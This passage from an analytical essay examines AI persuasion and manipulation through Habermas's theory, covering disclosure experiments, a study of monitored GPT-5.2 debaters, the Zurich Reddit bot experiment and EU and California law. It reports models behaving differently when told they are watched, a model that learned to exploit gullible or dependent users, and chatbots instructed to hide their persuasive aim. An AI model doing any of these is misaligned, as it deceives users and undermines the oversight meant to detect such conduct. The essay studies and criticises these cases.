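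Stating a system's goal to its users applies the avowal test to the whole system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that a persuasive chatbot lost about half of its persuasive effect when participants could read its instructions. Such a drop does not by itself show that a system is manipulative, since people may become wary of good reasons as well as bad ones. An honest canvasser might also persuade fewer voters if she began by announcing how much she wanted to change their minds.

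The results of a test also depend on who runs it. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to exploit only a few users, whose backgrounds hinted at gullibility or dependence. An assistant may therefore treat a tester who writes like a well-informed client better than the people she wants to protect.

### Do models act strategically when someone is watching?

Perhaps an assistant would also behave better if it had reason to expect inspection. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, claim to have found something like this, which they call functional strategic action. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence is conscious. The researchers varied only a notice in the instructions about who was observing.

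They measured vocabulary as the ratio of different words to total words and recorded how much it rose between the first round and the last. They also measured message length.

| What the notice said | Rise in vocabulary ratio | Average message, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
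| An automated AI auditor is monitoring you, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The vocabulary results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The five groups differed overall (p = .031), but after correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between debaters monitored by researchers and debaters with researchers as a passive audience (p = .034). The difference between monitored and unmonitored debaters, which the title is based on, was not statistically significant. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also infer that a human observer has more effect than an automated one, but that difference was even smaller. The effect on message length is statistically clear but small, with messages for a passive audience about 3% longer than the rest.

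The measure of vocabulary also rises when messages get shorter, because fewer words recur. Part of the change may therefore reflect message length in the last round. The researchers report a close replication, with three of four conditions averaging the same in both runs to one decimal place. Given how much individual sessions varied, averages from independent runs of twenty sessions would typically differ by one or two points. The raw data need checking before anyone relies on this agreement.

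Even a large and reliable change of register would not show an orientation towards success. A doctor says "myocardial infarction" to a colleague and "heart attack" to a patient so that each will understand her, and a speaker who never adapted to listeners would be bad at reaching an understanding. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo describe strategic action as fitting the form of a message to how others will receive it. This leaves out the part of Habermas's definition that matters here, influencing another person's decisions for one's own success. The experiment gave the debaters no goal that required changing anyone's mind, and it did not measure any effect on a hearer.

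A defender of their reading could appeal to Habermas's concept of dramaturgical action, in which people present themselves to an audience. De Vita (2016), in *Il sentimento come categoria politica*, reads him as placing it closer to strategic than to communicative action, partly because performers do not tell the truth about their inner world. A model that performs for researchers might then be acting strategically. But in 1981 Habermas allowed that self-presentation can be sincere, and said that it becomes covertly strategic to the extent that the performer treats the audience as opponents. To show that the model's performance was covertly strategic, the researchers would have needed evidence that it misled someone. Instead, they report that debaters in all five groups defended the same positions at much the same level, though monitored debaters used more numbered lists and bold headings.

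The same design would reveal more with the insurance assistant. In half of the conversations, researchers could tell the assistant that auditors will read the transcript, then compare how often it mentions in each half that the plan excludes surgery. If it gave the warning mainly when told about auditors, omitting it from the other conversations would help sell the plan and could leave a client worse off.

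Covas and Hidalgo Toledo are more cautious about agency than their title suggests. They trace the behaviour to people's choices about training data, rewards and deployment, and want those people held accountable.

### When the charge fits

A system trained to persuade engages in concealed strategic action when it would steer the user towards its objective even if her reasons counted against that objective, and she believes it would not. Presenting itself as a conversational partner is not enough to make its action concealed and strategic.

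The firm's assistant, trained only on sign-ups, probably meets the first condition whenever it recommends a plan, even when the plan is the right one and everything it says is true. It does not necessarily meet the condition when a client asks what an excess is and it gives the ordinary explanation. If it then persuades her that a high excess would suit her, it meets the condition again.

What the client takes the assistant for depends partly on how the firm presents it. Models readily write like attentive partners without being asked. In the forum study by Dönmez and Falenska, every model reply showed at least one of nine social dimensions, such as trust or support, while about 23% of human comments showed none. Still, a client who opens a chat window labelled "sales" expects a sales pitch, however friendly the wording. A program that argues an assigned side in a debating game is also openly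 strategic.

When an assistant is trained on users' approval, the charge of manipulation may fit only its conversations with the few users it has learned to exploit.

A general-purpose model that follows an operator's hidden instruction is open to the charge of concealed strategic action only while that instruction applies. If only one of two insurance websites gives the model such an instruction, someone who asks it for advice on both may encounter concealed strategic action on one and ordinary advice on the other, even if both recommend the same plan.

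## When the persuasive aim is disclosed

Suppose the insurance firm puts a notice above its chat window: "We trained this assistant to sell our plans." A client who reads and believes the notice knows that the conversation is meant to sell her a plan. By Habermas's definition, the assistant looks like an open strategic actor, and the firm no longer manipulates her by hiding its aim. How much this improves her position depends on what the notice leaves out and whether she listens any differently after reading it.

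### Four things to disclose

A firm can tell people that they are talking to a program, that the program aims to persuade them, on whose behalf, and by what methods, such as using their personal data or phrasing that has increased sales before. It can disclose any one of these facts without disclosing the others.

| What is open | Example | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | The insurance assistant introduces itself as "your AI adviser" | The firm trained it on sales |
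| It aims to persuade | A chatbot says it wants residents to oppose a new rail depot | A haulage company is paying for it |
| For whom it speaks | A bank's name appears above its help chat | The chat steers people with overdrafts towards loans |
| Its methods | A charity writes that it chose its examples to match the reader's past gifts | A program writes the letters signed "Margaret" |

Habermas's definition of manipulation clearly covers the insurance assistant and the bank, because they hide a strategic aim. The rail depot case is less clear. Residents know that somebody wants to change their minds, but not who stands to gain. If they knew that a haulage company was paying, they would probably examine the chatbot's stated concern for the local newts more closely. If naming the company would ruin the campaign, leaving it unnamed fails the avowal test.

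Hidden methods are harder to judge, since people who act strategically in the open may still keep some things to themselves. Poker players hide their cards, but a player who marks the deck is cheating, even though everyone at the table knows he wants to win. A car buyer expects the dealer to hide the lowest price he would accept. An insurance client expects a pitch, but not one that brings up her mortgage because the assistant has inferred from her messages that she is afraid of losing her job.

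### The advocate and the salesman

Jurors know that a defence barrister wants an acquittal and would have argued the other side if the prosecution had hired her. Because her aim is open, they do not expect her to believe the conclusion she argues for, and she does not vouch for her client's innocence. But they can still hold her to her factual claims. If she tells them that the street lamp was broken on the night of the robbery, she presents this as true. The prosecutor can call the council's engineer to deny it, and the barrister may not knowingly mislead the court.

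In 1971 Habermas regarded court proceedings as strategic action. By 1981 the legal philosopher Robert Alexy had persuaded him to see legal argument as a special case of discourse, even though each side wants to win.

A salesman who is open about wanting a sale is in a similar position, but without a judge. When he says that a kettle boils in two minutes, the buyer need not trust his motives, because she can return it if it takes five. But if he knows that it takes five, he is deceiving her. On Habermas's revised account, a speaker who discloses his aim can therefore still manipulate people with individual statements. Unlike the robber Apel had in mind, salesmen and sales assistants need people to believe they are honest.

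An assistant that declares its aim and then answers every question honestly is close to the open broker, whose dealings with clients may count as weak communicative action. But no one argues the other side to the client. Although the disclosure gives her a reason to check what the assistant tells her, it doesn't make checking any easier.

### Labels and warnings

Most experiments on disclosure have tested the simplest kind, a label telling readers that a machine wrote the text. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four little-debated policies, such as letting American colleges pay student athletes. They gave 1,601 Americans one message each, telling some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who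 wrote it.

On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved about 1 point less than those who saw the human label, and almost exactly as much as those who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Older readers may be an exception, since they moved about 3 points less under the AI label than under the human one.

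Some other studies did find that a label weakens a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. The studies may disagree because of what they measured, as people's ratings of a text do not reliably predict whether it changes their own opinion. The survey also describes experiments in which disclosing AI authorship did little to weaken messages tailored to the reader's personality. Tailoring that the sender does not disclose may therefore offset the persuasiveness lost to the label.

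Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an ordinary AI label with a warning that quoted a chatbot's instructions, and found that the chatbot lost half its effect when people could read them. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot, which argued in favour. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card and a permanent banner stating that their partner was an AI. A third saw the same label and a warning that began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The warning also named the position and included the chatbot's instruction not to reveal its aim.

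Support rose by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 points with the warning. The label probably failed to reduce the effect because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

The researchers had also told all the participants that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. Anyone could have worked out from this that it was meant to persuade them, but the warning still halved the chatbot's effect. Naming a sponsor evidently does not have the same effect as stating an aim, at least for people who have no reason to think about the connection.

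The warning disclosed the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The order may have caused much of the loss in persuasion, since learning that a speaker has been told to hide something gives people a reason for distrust beyond the aim itself. A campaign that told its chatbot to declare its purpose might lose less than half of its effect. On the other hand, participants had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, whereas people warned by a real campaign can close the window.

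Participants who saw the warning also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. Habermas's definition implies the opposite, because these participants knew what the chatbot was doing. Asking people whether someone manipulated them seems to measure whether they noticed an attempt, so successful manipulation will get low ratings. Warned participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A campaign therefore has good reason not to give such a warning unless a law requires it.

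### If the effect survives the warning

The part of the opinion change that disappeared with the warning evidently depended on people not having the chatbot's aim in mind. The averages do not show whom the warning affected. It may have prevented any persuasion in half of the people and had no effect on the rest, or it may have halved the change in everyone.

The chatbot's reasons may account for the 6.3 points that remained. It was instructed to lead with evidence and build a logical case, and a good reason for a policy is still a good reason when a paid advocate gives it. If so, disclosure removed the part of the effect that depended on misplaced trust, and the rest came from arguments a critical listener would accept anyway.

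But people can read that a speaker wants to change their minds, remember it, and still listen as they would to an adviser, because the conversation sounds no different. Habermas's categories depend on what the parties take themselves to be doing. If the client has read the notice but still assumes that the assistant would tell her about a better plan, the firm has met a formal requirement without changing her expectations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that the effect of a warning may also wear off as people get used to it.

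A researcher could test these explanations by varying both the notice and the quality of the arguments. Suppose that, without a notice, sound arguments move opinion by 14 points and bad ones by 11.

| What a notice might do | Sound arguments | Bad arguments | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 11 | People listen as before |
| Weaken everything equally | 7 | 5.5 | People are warier but judge no better |
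| Weaken mainly the bad arguments | 12 | 2 | People respond to reasons |

These figures are invented, and neither experiment varied the arguments in this way. Participants who saw the warning did report arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, which is some evidence of critical listening, though people can also argue this way against good points.

Habermas's theory allows that persuasion can be effective even when its aim is disclosed. If an advocate declares his aim, and his bad arguments still persuade people who know that aim and expect no better of him, he is not manipulating them in Habermas's sense as long as he does not lie, but they have not reached an agreement with him either.

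### Accounts with invented lives

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum that Monti and colleagues studied. They did not need to hide that they wanted to change people's minds, because everyone who comments there is supposed to be trying to do that, but they hid almost everything else.

*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that researchers posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, after reviewing them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments, on a forum with 3.8 million members. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients, or a Black person who opposed Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit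 Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers also used a separate AI to search the posting histories of the people they answered for signs of age, race, gender, location and political beliefs.

The invented life stories were the most serious deception. A reader can assess an argument about sentencing without knowing who makes it, but a survivor's account of a crime is evidence only if the survivor is real. Like the mother's story at the council meeting, such an account also discourages objections, so the false identity protected the comment from the scrutiny that the forum exists to provide.

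By Habermas's definition, the researchers were manipulating the members. The accounts appeared to belong to people arguing from their own experience, the researchers knew that they did not, and the comments would hardly have worked if their origin had been truthfully disclosed. This judgment doesn't depend on what the language model intended, because people read its comments before posting them.

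The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. They have a point about method, since people who sign up for a paid survey know they are being studied and may react differently from people who argue in their own time. But in most cases of benign deception we have to guess whether people would have accepted it beforehand, and here the members' own forum had prohibited such comments.

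The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. They also claimed that the researchers had changed the design after getting ethical approval, without a further review. Sharwood reported in The Register that the university considered suppressing publication disproportionate, because the project yielded important insights and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". The university stood by its approval but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as quoted by the technology site BGR.

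The university's reply assessed how likely the comments were to hurt anyone, but the moderators objected to what the researchers had done to the members, an objection that stands even if nobody was hurt. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without unwitting participants. El-Sayed and colleagues find that existing efforts to limit the harms of AI persuasion similarly prioritize harmful outcomes over harm done in the process of persuading.

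### What the law requires

European law is also concerned mainly with outcomes. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited harmful manipulation by AI systems (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). The ban covers supplying or using systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

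The ban goes further than Habermas's definition in some respects. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, it can cover techniques that people recognise but cannot resist, which would include some guilt trips. It can also cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it to.

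But the ban would probably not cover the assistant that hides its training on sales and recommends the right plan, because the client suffers no significant harm and might have chosen the same plan anyway. According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the guidelines, the Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but explains the system's objectives and how it works. An assistant that hid its objectives would not fit this description, but it would not necessarily break the law.

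Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing this duty and the ban on manipulation on the same date (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). This year's amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the transparency duties (Goodwin, *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now in Force*, 2026). Certain systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to meet one of those duties, which is to mark generated content in a machine-readable form (Mondaq, 2026).

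Of the four things a notice could disclose, Article 50 mainly covers the one that made no difference in the British experiment. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider has to inform people of the "artificial, non-human nature" of what they are talking to. AI agents that book, buy or negotiate must also disclose whom they are acting for. The guidelines list insurance among the fields where periodic reminders are likely to be necessary, because the risk of misleading people is greater there. The firm's assistant might therefore have to repeat several times that it is an AI without ever mentioning what the firm trained it to do.

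Other laws may fill part of the gap. EU consumer law prohibits misleading omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service. An EU regulation also requires advertisers to label political advertisements as such, name the sponsor and explain any use of personal data to target them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that this regulation does not govern chatbots but propose it as a model. Because a firm could misreport its chatbot's purpose, they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

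The AI Act also exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, so a repeat of the Zurich experiment might not need an AI label. Ethical standards for research would still apply, and the moderators had accused the university of neglecting them.

California's law is older and narrower. It dates from 1 July 2019, according to Sampson and Van Eecke's *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive her about the content of the communication and so win a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses that it is a bot is not liable. The insurance firm could therefore satisfy the section with the words "I'm an automated assistant" while still hiding the sales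 training. The Zurich comments would probably have fallen outside it because they were not meant to sell anything or win votes. A bill to amend the law passed the Assembly in June 2025, but a state Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### Advertising inside an assistant

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to logged-in American adults on its Free and Go tiers, and it later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that answers will remain "independent and unbiased". The advertisements have a grey background and the label "Sponsored". Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the launch, grants that OpenAI has set the advertisements apart, but warns that the company now has something new to optimise for and predicts that advertising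 will change it.

An advertisement in a labelled grey box is open strategic action. A user who asks about back pain and sees one for an insurer knows that it is meant to persuade her. If the company marks what advertisers have paid for, she will also suppose that nobody has paid for the rest, and she will trust the answer more than she would on a site with no labels. The implied promise that the answer is independent of advertisers is thus a form of proxy sincerity.

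So far, the claim that OpenAI keeps this promise comes mainly from OpenAI itself. The company could let outsiders test it by comparing ChatGPT's answers to the same questions with and without a relevant advertiser. OpenAI has a commercial incentive to break the promise, since Salvi and colleagues found that a model told to steer people towards sponsored books was far more effective than one that only listed them first. Anthropic, a competitor, has publicly promised to keep its assistant Claude free of advertising. If ChatGPT's answers ever began to favour advertisers, the grey boxes would make this harder to notice, because users would be looking for advertising inside them.
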